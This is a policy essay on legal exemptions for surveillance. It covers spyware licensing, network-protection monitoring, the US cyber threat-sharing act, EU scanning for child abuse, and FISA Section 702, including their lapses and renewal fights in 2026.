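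The injunction applies whether the target is a terrorist or a journalist, so a court can enforce it without examining anyone's purpose. Proving a breach is still difficult. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links. Its only evidence was a declaration by an investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, who said the accounts had technical features previously associated with NSO but did not explain how he had identified them. WhatsApp feared the details would help spyware companies avoid detection.

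Hamilton refused on 16 October because the evidence was not "clear and convincing", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now, who said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". But a court can hardly punish a company on an accusation it cannot test. Showing the methods only to the judge and NSO's outside lawyers might work as a compromise, though Apple dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 partly because it feared that sensitive security information would get out.

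### Whether anyone can police the promise

Defenders of the exemption can point out that police sometimes need to read the messages of kidnappers or terrorists who use encrypted apps. Hacking one suspect's phone also does less damage than weakening encryption for everyone, as the export limits of the 1990s did. On this view, the failures came from careless licensing. Italy did not have to approve 46 countries at once, and Israel could have defined terrorism and serious crime before 2021. Licensing states could require every system to keep a record of its targets that operators cannot alter, and renew a licence only after an independent auditor has checked that record. Pressure on sellers has also occasionally worked, as when Hacking Team cancelled its contract with Sudan after UN investigators began asking questions.

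Critics reply that a state's promise differs from a company's because the state decides what counts as a crime and controls the evidence. A government that wants to spy on its political opponents can first open a criminal investigation into them. It can also classify the records, and it is unlikely to let a foreign auditor read its list of counter-terrorism targets. The licensing state may not want to look closely, since spyware sales can help it gain allies. In August 2021, UN human rights experts called for a moratorium on sales until states had agreed on rules to protect human rights. A moratorium would also take the tools away from honest police forces, while governments with enough skill could build their own.

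The record mostly supports opponents' doubts about the value of a promise to use spyware only against crime and terrorism. Investigators uncovered the abuses through victims' phones, warnings from technology companies, a leak and a change of government, not through a licensing authority checking a declaration. Auditing records of who was targeted might detect abuse better, but no major exporting state is known to require it.

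A buyer's own institutions can sometimes enforce limits that the seller's state cannot. Polish prosecutors could bring charges over the use of Pegasus because the records survived and the party that had bought it lost an election. A licensing authority would therefore learn more from checking whether a buyer has independent courts and competitive elections than from the assurances the buyer signs. Even that check would not have prevented the Polish abuses, because Poland was an EU democracy when it bought the system.

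## Exemptions for private monitoring that protects networks and children

Companies as well as governments read other people's messages. Telephone companies, employers and messaging services monitor traffic on their own systems, often to protect those systems or their users. The US Wiretap Act makes unauthorised interception a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so these companies need an exemption too.

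Section 2511(2)(a)(i) of Title 18 lets a communications provider's staff intercept, disclose or use a communication in the normal course of their work if this is "a necessary incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". A company that carries calls for the public may not listen in at random, except to check quality. No official approves the monitoring beforehand, so a court considers it only if prosecutors use the recordings or a customer sues.

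### Blue boxes and cloned phones

In the 1960s some callers avoided long-distance charges with a blue box, a device that imitated the network's control tones. One telephone company suspected a customer of this and recorded all his calls for about three months. Prosecutors used the recordings to convict him of a gambling offence. In *Bubis v. United States* (1967), the Ninth Circuit ruled the recordings inadmissible. It accepted that the company could protect itself, but found that proving the theft did not require recording every conversation for three months. The court applied an older statute, a year before the Wiretap Act, but later judges reasoned in much the same way.

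Telephone companies then became more selective, using equipment that detected the blue box's tone and recorded only calls that appeared fraudulent. Courts generally allowed this. In *United States v. Harvey* (1976), the Eighth Circuit read the exception as requiring the company to act reasonably. A federal judge in Florida later required a "substantial nexus" between the phone a company monitored and the fraud it was investigating.

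*McClelland v. McGrath* (1998) is the clearest refusal to let police use the exception. Officers in Illinois traced a kidnapper's calls to a cloned mobile phone, which billed its calls to another customer's account. They asked the phone company to listen and pass on anything that might help them find him. It did, and they arrested him. He sued the officers, who argued that the company could lawfully monitor a stolen service. The judge replied that the company might have been entitled to listen on its own initiative, but the police could not ask it to do so without following the procedure for a wiretap.

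A company can therefore give recordings to police if it made them to protect itself, but police cannot use the company to avoid getting a court order. Judges still have to decide why the company listened, though they can partly rely on measurable facts, such as how many calls it recorded and for how long. A jury in a biological weapons case can similarly consider the quantity of a toxin.

### Watching computer trespassers

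This arrangement left a gap for computer break-ins. A company could watch an intruder on its own server, but if it lacked the skill and asked the FBI to do it, the agents generally needed a wiretap order. The Justice Department compared the company to a homeowner who finds a burglar and can call the police.

Congress accepted the comparison in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Police may now intercept a computer trespasser's communications without a court order if the computer's owner or operator authorises it, the officers are conducting a lawful investigation, they have reasonable grounds to think the communications are relevant to it, and they don't capture anyone else's communications. The last condition can be hard to meet on a busy server, where the intruder's traffic mixes with other users' traffic.

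A trespasser is someone who uses the computer without authorisation. The definition leaves out anyone the owner knows has a contract for access, so an internet provider cannot use the exception to let police watch a paying customer who breaks its rules. Critics objected that the exception sets no time limit on the monitoring and does not require anyone to tell the person monitored afterwards. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, together with 15 other provisions of the act. After hearings and two short extensions, Congress made the exception permanent in March 2006.

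### The information-sharing act of 2015

Both exceptions mainly help the owner of the system under attack and are much less useful to a company that wants to warn others. Congress addressed this in December 2015 by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act as part of a spending bill. The act does not require anyone to share information.

An electricity company that discovers someone is emailing malware to its staff can use the act only if it has a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or a vulnerability. Breaking a website's consumer terms of service is not a threat by itself, so a streaming service could not use the act to look for customers who share passwords.

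For that purpose, the company may monitor its own systems despite any other law, including the Wiretap Act. It may also monitor another organisation's systems with written consent, which is how many small businesses get their security. The company does not have to show that its own property is at risk.

The company may also use a "defensive measure", meaning anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, such as blocking the attacker's server or quarantining the attachments. The definition excludes a measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system belonging to someone who has not consented, so the company cannot break into the attacker's server to delete stolen files. This limit matters because attackers often work through hijacked computers, and the server might belong to a dentist who does not know that anyone else is using it. The word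 "substantially" leaves some room for minor damage.

The company can then share "cyber threat indicators", the details that others need to recognise the attack, such as the sender's address and a fingerprint of the attachment. Before sharing, it must check for personal information not directly related to the threat and remove it, or use software that does this. The duty is fairly forgiving because it covers only what the company knows at the time to be personal information about a specific individual.

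If the company follows these rules, nobody can successfully sue it for the monitoring or the sharing. For this protection to apply, sharing with the federal government usually has to go through a Department of Homeland Security system. The act also protects the sharing from antitrust claims and public-records requests. It does not give similar immunity for defensive measures, so a company that blocks the wrong server could still be sued.

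Besides cybersecurity, the government may use the information it receives to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to serious threats to children. It may also use it to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets, but not illegal gambling, which was Bubis's offence. Agencies generally can't use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, because otherwise few companies would send it.

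Privacy groups called the act a surveillance law in disguise because police could receive information they would normally need a court's permission to collect. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2018 that agencies had adopted the privacy procedures the act required, and joint reports by the agencies' inspectors general described no known harm to anyone's privacy. But these reviews covered federal agencies and relied largely on their records, and nobody reviewed how companies monitored their networks under the act.

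Underuse was a more obvious problem. In 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that participants in the department's automated sharing system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared dropped by 93%. These figures leave out private exchanges between companies, which nobody counts but which may be the more important part of the system.

### An act that keeps expiring

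The act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress did not renew it in time because of a dispute over government funding, and the protections lapsed until 12 November, when the law that ended the government shutdown restored them to the end of January 2026. They lapsed again for a few days before another spending law extended them to 30 September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts these two lapses, but Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) refers to "a handful".

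A third stopgap moved the date to 11 December 2026, so the act is still in force early that month. On 8 December, House leaders introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the act again, Matishak reported. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal.

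The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he would accept a long-term renewal only if it included a provision on free speech. Paul has long accused the government's cybersecurity agency of pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts. That complaint, whatever its merits, has little to do with how an electricity company handles malware. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

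A lapse changes less than the warnings might suggest. Companies can still monitor their own networks under the provider exception, or with the consent that most employers get from their staff. The act also still protects anything a company did before it expired. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014, before the act existed, that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law.

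However, a company that shares something new during a lapse has no immunity if a customer sues, and its warning to the government may be open to a public-records request. Its lawyers may want to review each exchange, and a warning about an attack loses much of its value within hours. Industry groups and federal officials feared that companies would share less, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). This is plausible, but no agency appears to have published figures for the lapses. The government's own system had already lost most of its traffic, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further fall was due to the law's lapse.

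### Scanning messages for child abuse in the EU

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but until December 2020 it did not cover web-based email or messaging apps. Some of these services were already scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse. A new definition of electronic communications then brought them under the directive. Almost by accident, this removed the legal basis for the scanning, and the companies needed an exemption to continue.

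Regulation 2021/1232 restored it in the summer of 2021 by suspending two articles of the directive for companies that chose to scan, while the EU negotiated a permanent law. Unlike the American act, the regulation gave companies no immunity from lawsuits, and they still had to comply with general data protection law.

Most scanning looks for known images by comparing a hash of each picture with the hashes of images that specialists have confirmed as abuse. Other software uses AI to look for new abuse images, or for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. These methods have to estimate what a picture or conversation contains, so they make more mistakes.

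The current version of the regulation, in the text published by the Council of the EU, sets out the conditions:

- The company may scan only to find, report and remove abuse material or to detect grooming, and must use the least intrusive technology available.
- Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about.
- The company must assess the privacy risks of each technology and consult its data protection regulator before using it.
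- A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it.
- The company must tell users about the scanning, let them complain, delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months and publish a yearly report.

The regulation does not apply to voice calls.

#### Volumes and error rates

The companies' reports are the main evidence of how the exemption has worked. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects figures from five companies, four of which found more than one item in 2024.

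| Company | Found in the EU, 2024 | Error rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.5 million items | 0.12% | Items restored, as a share of all those Meta acted on |
| Microsoft | More than 5,800 items | None given | Microsoft said it had too little data |
| Yubo | 4,484 cases | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action |
| Google | 1,824 items | 0.54% | Automatic matches that reviewers rejected |

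The error rates are not comparable. Meta's counts only mistakes that it reversed after an appeal, so it leaves out wrongly accused users who did not appeal. Google's covers only its search for known images, while that of Yubo, a social app for young people, covers new images and grooming. The gap between Google's rate and Yubo's probably reflects the difficulty of the two tasks more than differences between the companies.

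The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash-matching tool, produces at most one false match in 50 billion. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, so at that rate it should see about one false match every five years.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, gives a far higher error rate of 50% to 75% in *Chat control evaluation report*, citing German police and a former EU commissioner. Part of the difference may come from the definition of an error. Software can match an image correctly even though the sender committed no crime, and Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law.

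It is even less clear whether the scanning leads to convictions. Breyer quotes the Commission admitting that it could not establish a clear link between convictions and the companies' reports. France identified 60 children in 2024 and received about 165,000 reports, but its records are incomplete. Germany's figure of 19,344 children includes cases with no connection to the internet.

The European Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient" to settle whether the exemption was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. Breyer calls this a fallacy, and he is right that missing evidence cannot justify an intrusion on everyone's privacy. But missing evidence doesn't show that the scanning is useless either. Police have identified some children through the resulting reports, and the companies have removed millions of images.

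#### Expiry and revival

The regulation was due to expire in August 2024, but the EU extended it to 3 April 2026 because the permanent law was not ready. That law still wasn't ready in December 2025, when the Commission proposed extending the regulation by two more years.

Parliament wanted a narrower exemption, while the national governments wanted the Commission's version unchanged. In March 2026 Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension to August 2027 that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*). Talks between Parliament and the governments broke down on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail*, 2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption expired (European Parliament,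 *Child sexual abuse online*, second press release, 2026).

A Commission spokesperson told reporters that companies could no longer look for abuse in private messages without a legal basis, according to heise online's *Chat control*. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said in a joint statement that they would continue taking "voluntary action" anyway (Snap, *Reaffirming Our Commitment to Child Safety*, 2026). Three weeks later, Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’* that lawyers described the companies' position as a grey area with a growing risk of legal challenges.

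The governments tried again in July, at a stage when Parliament needed an absolute majority of 360 members to reject or amend their text, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Parliament reached that majority for an amendment excluding any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out scanning a message on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it. The governments accepted the amendment to save time, but reserved their position on the permanent law, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

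Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2026/1881* (2026) notes that the new law, Regulation 2026/1881, appeared in the EU's official journal on 28 July. It took effect three days later, remains in force as of December 2026, and expires on 3 April 2028. Companies that were already scanning without having consulted their regulator got eight months to complete the consultation, provided they started it within the first month.

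### What the sunset clauses did

Legislators put a sunset clause in an exemption so that someone has to justify it again. This worked reasonably well for the computer-trespasser exception, which Congress examined and then made permanent. It also had some effect in Europe, where Parliament used the expiry to obtain an exclusion for encrypted messages that the governments had refused in March. Congress has extended the American information-sharing act three times for short periods without resolving the dispute over its long-term renewal.

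The harm from a lapse depends on how companies react. When scanning first lost its legal basis in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. Reports of abuse from the EU fell by about 58% until the exemption took effect, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American charity that receives most of the companies' reports. During the second lapse, in 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, kept scanning, so that lapse may have done less damage.

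Encryption may matter more than either gap. The charity's reports from EU chat, messaging and email services fell by 59% between 2023 and 2024, while the exemption was in force. The charity attributes the global fall in reports that year partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse.

The exemption's expiry in 2026 also ended the regulation's safeguards, such as human confirmation and yearly reports, because they were conditions of the exemption. The largest companies still went on scanning for almost four months, restrained only by general data protection law. A sunset clause is written on the assumption that the exempt activity will stop when the exemption does. If companies are confident enough to carry on, the scanning continues without the safeguards. Large companies can bear that legal risk more easily than small ones.

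Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security firm Finite State, told The IT Nerd that repeated short renewals were "counterproductive" to the free flow of threat information. His firm's industry benefits from the act, but his point is reasonable, because a company deciding whether to build a system for sharing threat data will hesitate if its legal protection might last only three months.

A deadline also does little good if lawmakers get the evidence too late to use it. The Commission published its report on the old exemption in November 2025, about four months before the expiry date, and the data were too poor to answer the main question. Under the new regulation, its next report is due at the end of January 2028, which will leave Parliament and the governments about nine weeks to read it, negotiate and vote.

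## Exemptions for foreign intelligence and national security

For much of the twentieth century, US presidents assumed that foreign intelligence was exempt from the warrant requirement, and ordered wiretaps on suspected spies without asking a judge. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups it considered dangerous, but did not decide whether it needed one for foreign powers and their agents. Senate investigators later revealed that agencies had used national security to justify spying on civil rights leaders, journalists and war protesters.

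The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 began requiring intelligence agencies to get a court order for electronic surveillance, but on different terms from the police. To approve an ordinary criminal wiretap, a judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing a crime and that the tap will pick up evidence of it. Under FISA, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account to be monitored. A foreign diplomat therefore qualifies as a target even if nobody suspects her of a crime. An American generally qualifies only if his work for the foreign power involves, or may involve, a crime such as espionage or terrorism.

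Applications go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose 11 federal judges meet in secret and normally hear only the government's side. Targets seldom learn about the surveillance unless prosecutors use it against them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, publishes yearly figures. In 2025 the court issued 278 orders of this individual kind, covering an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were Americans, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). ("Americans" here includes permanent residents and US companies.)

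### From "the purpose" to "a significant purpose"

Prosecutors had a reason to prefer FISA orders to criminal wiretaps, because the orders were easier to get in some cases and stayed secret for longer. The 1978 Act guarded against this by requiring a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. Courts took "the purpose" to mean the primary purpose. From 1995 the Justice Department also limited contact between its intelligence investigators and its prosecutors, a separation officials called "the wall", so that nobody could accuse the prosecutors of running the surveillance.

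In August 2001 an FBI agent in New York wanted criminal investigators to help find Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack a plane two weeks later. Headquarters refused, citing the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks concluded that the officials had misunderstood the rules, but the episode helped discredit the rules anyway. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 changed the wording of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act so that gathering foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The Bush administration had asked for "a purpose", an even weaker requirement.

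In May 2002 the surveillance court tried to keep part of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. It accepted that investigators and prosecutors could share information, but ruled that prosecutors could not direct the surveillance. It also disclosed that the government had admitted errors in about 75 earlier applications. The government appealed to a special review court, which Congress had created in 1978 but which had never heard a case.

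The review court ruled for the government that November. It found that the 1978 Act had never required a strict separation, because convicting a spy is one way to protect the country from spying. Under the new wording, the government could use FISA as long as it had a realistic alternative to prosecuting the target, such as recruiting him as a double agent or watching him to identify his contacts. It could not use FISA solely to punish past crimes, or to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence. The court thought FISA's procedures came close to those for an ordinary warrant, and that the seriousness of the threat made up for the difference.

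Civil liberties groups objected that the government could now use FISA when its main aim was prosecution, without meeting the standard for a criminal wiretap. An official can nearly always name an alternative to prosecution, and judges give the certification considerable deference. The groups had submitted written arguments but were not parties to the case, and the Supreme Court refused their request to review it.

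In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, then secretly searched his home and tapped his phones under FISA. The government apologised and paid him $2 million. In 2007 a federal judge ruled in his case that the "significant purpose" test was unconstitutional, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because the settlement left him nothing more to gain. Other appeals courts have upheld the test. The old wording probably would not have protected Mayfield, since an apparent fingerprint match could also have persuaded a judge to approve a criminal wiretap.

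### Surveillance without individual orders

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removed the need for an order naming each target. It applies to non-Americans outside the United States whose messages pass through American companies.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the surveillance court. These describe the kinds of intelligence the agencies want, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments, and the rules for choosing targets and handling their messages. The court approves the rules but not the individual targets. An analyst at the NSA can then pick a foreign official's email address, write down why it is likely to yield foreign intelligence, and have the email provider hand over the official's messages.

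Foreign intelligence includes information that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, so an official such as a trade negotiator could be a target without being suspected of spying or any crime. The purpose test therefore excludes fairly little. ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, compared with 204,968 in 2019.

If a professor in Chicago exchanges emails with an official the NSA is targeting, the NSA collects her side of the correspondence too. The agencies call this incidental collection, although they know it will happen. They may not target the official in order to monitor the professor. But once her emails are in the database, an analyst can search for her by name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

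The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center each search the data they hold. The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025. Most of the controversy has still been about the FBI, because it works mainly inside the United States and can use what it finds to prosecute people there.

### Searching for the victims of hackers

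The FBI sometimes searches collected messages for Americans it considers possible victims rather than suspects. Officials call these defensive or victim searches. For example, if the NSA is collecting a foreign hacking group's messages and the FBI thinks the group plans to attack power companies, an agent can search those messages for the companies' names, network addresses and staff email addresses. If the hackers have discussed one of the companies or sent it a malicious link, the FBI can warn that company.

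Defensive searches account for much of the largest number in the debate. ODNI (2022) reported "fewer than 3,394,053" FBI searches for Americans' information in the year to November 2021, up from fewer than 1,324,057 the year before. UPI (2022) described this as up to 3.4 million queries for data relating to US citizens, which was a fair reading of the upper limit. The number of citizens searched for was lower. The FBI counted repeated searches for the same term separately, and one person might have ten terms, including a passport number and several email addresses. Some terms belonged to companies. The FBI also ran terms in batches, and if one term in a batch of 100 belonged to an American, the system counted all 100.

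About 1.9 million of the search terms concerned potential victims of foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. The Justice Department reviewed these searches and found that they complied with the rules. These terms made up 56% of the total and roughly nine-tenths of the increase over the previous year. Without them, the upper limit on the count would still have been about 1.5 million, so the hacking investigation does not explain why the FBI searched so often in a normal year.

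A victim search can also return messages unrelated to the hacking. If an agent looks up a power company's engineer across the whole database, the results may include her emails to a cousin abroad who is a target for another reason. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded in 2023 that most defensive searches raised the same privacy risks as other searches for Americans. Its view appears in *PCLOB Report on FISA Section 702* (2023), a selection of quotations compiled by the Brennan Center, which advocates tighter rules.

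### Misuse and the reforms of 2024

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up racial justice protesters, people who took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and crime victims. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread". Some staff misunderstood the rules, and the FBI's software had included Section 702 data in their searches by default. But the oversight board found several deliberate attempts to get around the rules.

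In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed two of its main systems so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and it required extra approval for batch searches of 100 terms or more. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 made stricter versions of these controls law. FBI staff must now write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American, and a lawyer must approve every batch search. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to help prevent death or serious injury or to meet its duty to disclose evidence in court.

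The same law also widened the programme by letting agencies use it to collect intelligence on international drug trafficking. They can now demand help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from hotels, homes, restaurants and some community facilities. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, told Congress that this covered a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

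The FBI's yearly counts have fallen sharply:

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fewer than 1,324,057 | All searches, including repeats |
| 2021 | Fewer than 3,394,053 | All searches, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different terms |

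The change in counting explains only a little of the drop, because the 2021 figure was still nearly 3 million in a later recount that excluded repeats. Most of the fall came before Congress acted. In 2022 the FBI ran no victim search on the scale of the previous year's, and its staff no longer searched the data by accident. Changing a default setting may have prevented more searches than the statute did, though the count fell by another 90% in the year the statute took effect.

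Supporters of the programme argue that the reforms have solved the problem. A briefing by the Senate Republican Leader (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that cited an October 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general as evidence that the reforms appear to be working. Goitein replied that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches, so the real number of searches could be much higher. The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the year before, an increase ODNI described as slight.

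Since January 2025 the FBI has had to record how many of its search terms mainly serve to protect the person it looks up. It counted 786 in the first 11 months, about a tenth of the year's total, excluding cases where the agent was unsure. By comparison, 3,934 terms concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation. Defensive searches have fallen from most of the count in 2021 to a small part of it.

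### The proposed warrant rule

Privacy advocates in both parties want agencies to get a warrant before they search the data for an American's communications. A judge would have to find probable cause, as for a criminal wiretap or an individual FISA order. In April 2024 the House rejected such a rule in a 212–212 tie. The proposal made exceptions for emergencies that threatened life or serious injury, for people who consented, and for searches that used a known cyber-threat signature.

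A signature is a trace that identifies an attack, such as a distinctive piece of malicious code. An agency could search for that code to find out who had received it. This exception would help in some hacking cases, but it does not quite fit the 2021 search, in which the FBI used terms related to the potential victims to look for any sign of them in the hackers' messages. Under the proposed rule, the FBI would have needed the victims' consent, an emergency or a warrant.

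Consent may be easier to get than it sounds. The oversight board reported that the FBI had sometimes asked potential victims for their email addresses so that it could search for them, and knew of nobody who had refused. A power company could presumably consent on behalf of thousands of its addresses. But contacting everyone behind 1.9 million terms would take a long time, and a request could reveal that the government was watching the hackers. To avoid these problems, Congress could exempt searches confined to the messages of known hackers, which would not include the engineer's emails to her cousin.

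#### Arguments for a warrant

The oversight board's majority found little evidence that searches for Americans were worth the intrusion. The government could not identify any criminal prosecution that had resulted from one, and gave the board little justification for the nearly 5 million such searches the FBI made from 2019 to 2022. It easily showed, however, that the programme as a whole was valuable. Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the board, thought that in the FBI's best examples, including those about victims, the government could probably have shown probable cause or used an exception.

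One court has agreed that the Constitution can require a warrant. In a ruling that became public early in 2025, a federal judge found that agents should have had a warrant to search the data for information about Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident who pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. The judge let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this was the first decision to find that a warrant was required, and the case is on appeal.

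#### Arguments against a warrant

The main legal objection is that the government already lawfully has the messages. *Section 702*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares searching them to the FBI looking at a suspect's tax returns, which it can get from the tax authority without a warrant. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that searching the messages is not a separate search under the Constitution. The comparison is imperfect, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government, while the professor in Chicago thought she was writing only to the official.

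AP's *A key U.S. government surveillance tool should face new limits* (2023) reported officials' warnings that court approval could delay fast-moving terrorism and espionage investigations. Probable cause is also hard to show early in an investigation, when an agent has only a name and wants to know if it matters. A hacking victim is neither a criminal nor a foreign agent, so it is unclear what a judge would need probable cause to believe.

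Requiring the surveillance court to approve even a fraction of the agencies' searches would also greatly increase its work. The court issued 278 individual orders in 2025, while the FBI searched for 7,413 terms and the other three agencies reported another 7,724. Requiring approval only when an agent wanted to read the results would be more manageable, since many searches find nothing.

The oversight board's majority proposed something close to this in 2023. *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained* (Marquis, 2023) describes the proposal, under which the court would approve an American's name or address as a search term before an agency could see the results. CyberScoop noted that this would not require a warrant based on probable cause, though Franklin favoured one. The proposal would suit victim searches better than a full warrant, because the FBI would not need to accuse the victim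 of anything. It has attracted less support in Congress than either a full warrant or no new rule.

### The expiry of Section 702 in 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for two years, to 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House wanted a longer renewal, but Republicans who favoured stronger privacy protections helped defeat both a five-year extension and an 18-month one. Three days before the deadline, Congress extended the law to 30 April, as Kim and Ferris reported for CNN.

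On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill had no warrant requirement, but it increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements about its searches for Americans (ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026)). It did not become law. The next day Congress passed a second short extension, this one for 45 days. The House vote on the extension was 261 to 111, according to Michigan Public.

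Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's most persistent critic in the Senate, obtained a concession in return. The surveillance court had issued a secret opinion in March when it approved the programme for another year. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that the deal would guarantee that the opinion would be declassified within 15 days. The court's order was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the news site anoni.net.

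Support among Democrats then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a federal housing agency, to lead ODNI temporarily. On 11 June a bill to extend Section 702 for three more weeks failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, short of the two-thirds majority it needed (Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026)). Section 702 expired at the end of the following day, its first lapse since it was enacted in 2008.

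The surveillance continued because, under the 2008 law, any order in force when Section 702 expires stays valid until it runs out, and the court had approved a full year of surveillance in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still hand over messages and are still protected from lawsuits, and that the court can still enforce its orders. The limits on searches also remain, unlike the EU's safeguards on message scanning, which lapsed together with the exemption.

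The Brennan Center calculates that collection under Section 702 can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a FISA order for each target whose messages it collects in the United States. It could not realistically get orders for most of its about 350,000 targets. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order might protect Americans less well than Section 702, which the oversight board found had stronger privacy safeguards than the presidential order that governs most spying abroad.

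Congress had not restored the law by 4 December. In November the attorney general and the heads of ODNI and the CIA urged it to do so, warning that delay would put lives at risk. Some supporters hope to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil liberties groups have objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to act before the new Congress meets in January. Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms and says he has never felt so close to winning them. The March date probably helps him, because supporters cannot yet point to any intelligence lost because of the lapse.

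Even a full warrant rule would protect only Americans. An agency could go on searching for a German or a Brazilian without one.

### The EU's data-retention cases

European governments have claimed a broader exemption in their disputes with the EU's Court of Justice over phone and internet records. These records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In 2014 the court struck down an EU directive that made companies keep everyone's records for six months to two years. In 2016 it ruled that member states could not use their own laws to make companies keep everyone's records to fight crime.

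Several governments argued that the ePrivacy Directive did not apply to national security. The directive excludes state security, and the EU treaty leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state, a principle the EU later repeated in its AI Act. In October 2020, in cases from Britain, France and Belgium, the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument where a government requires companies to keep or hand over data, because such a requirement regulates the companies, which the directive covers.

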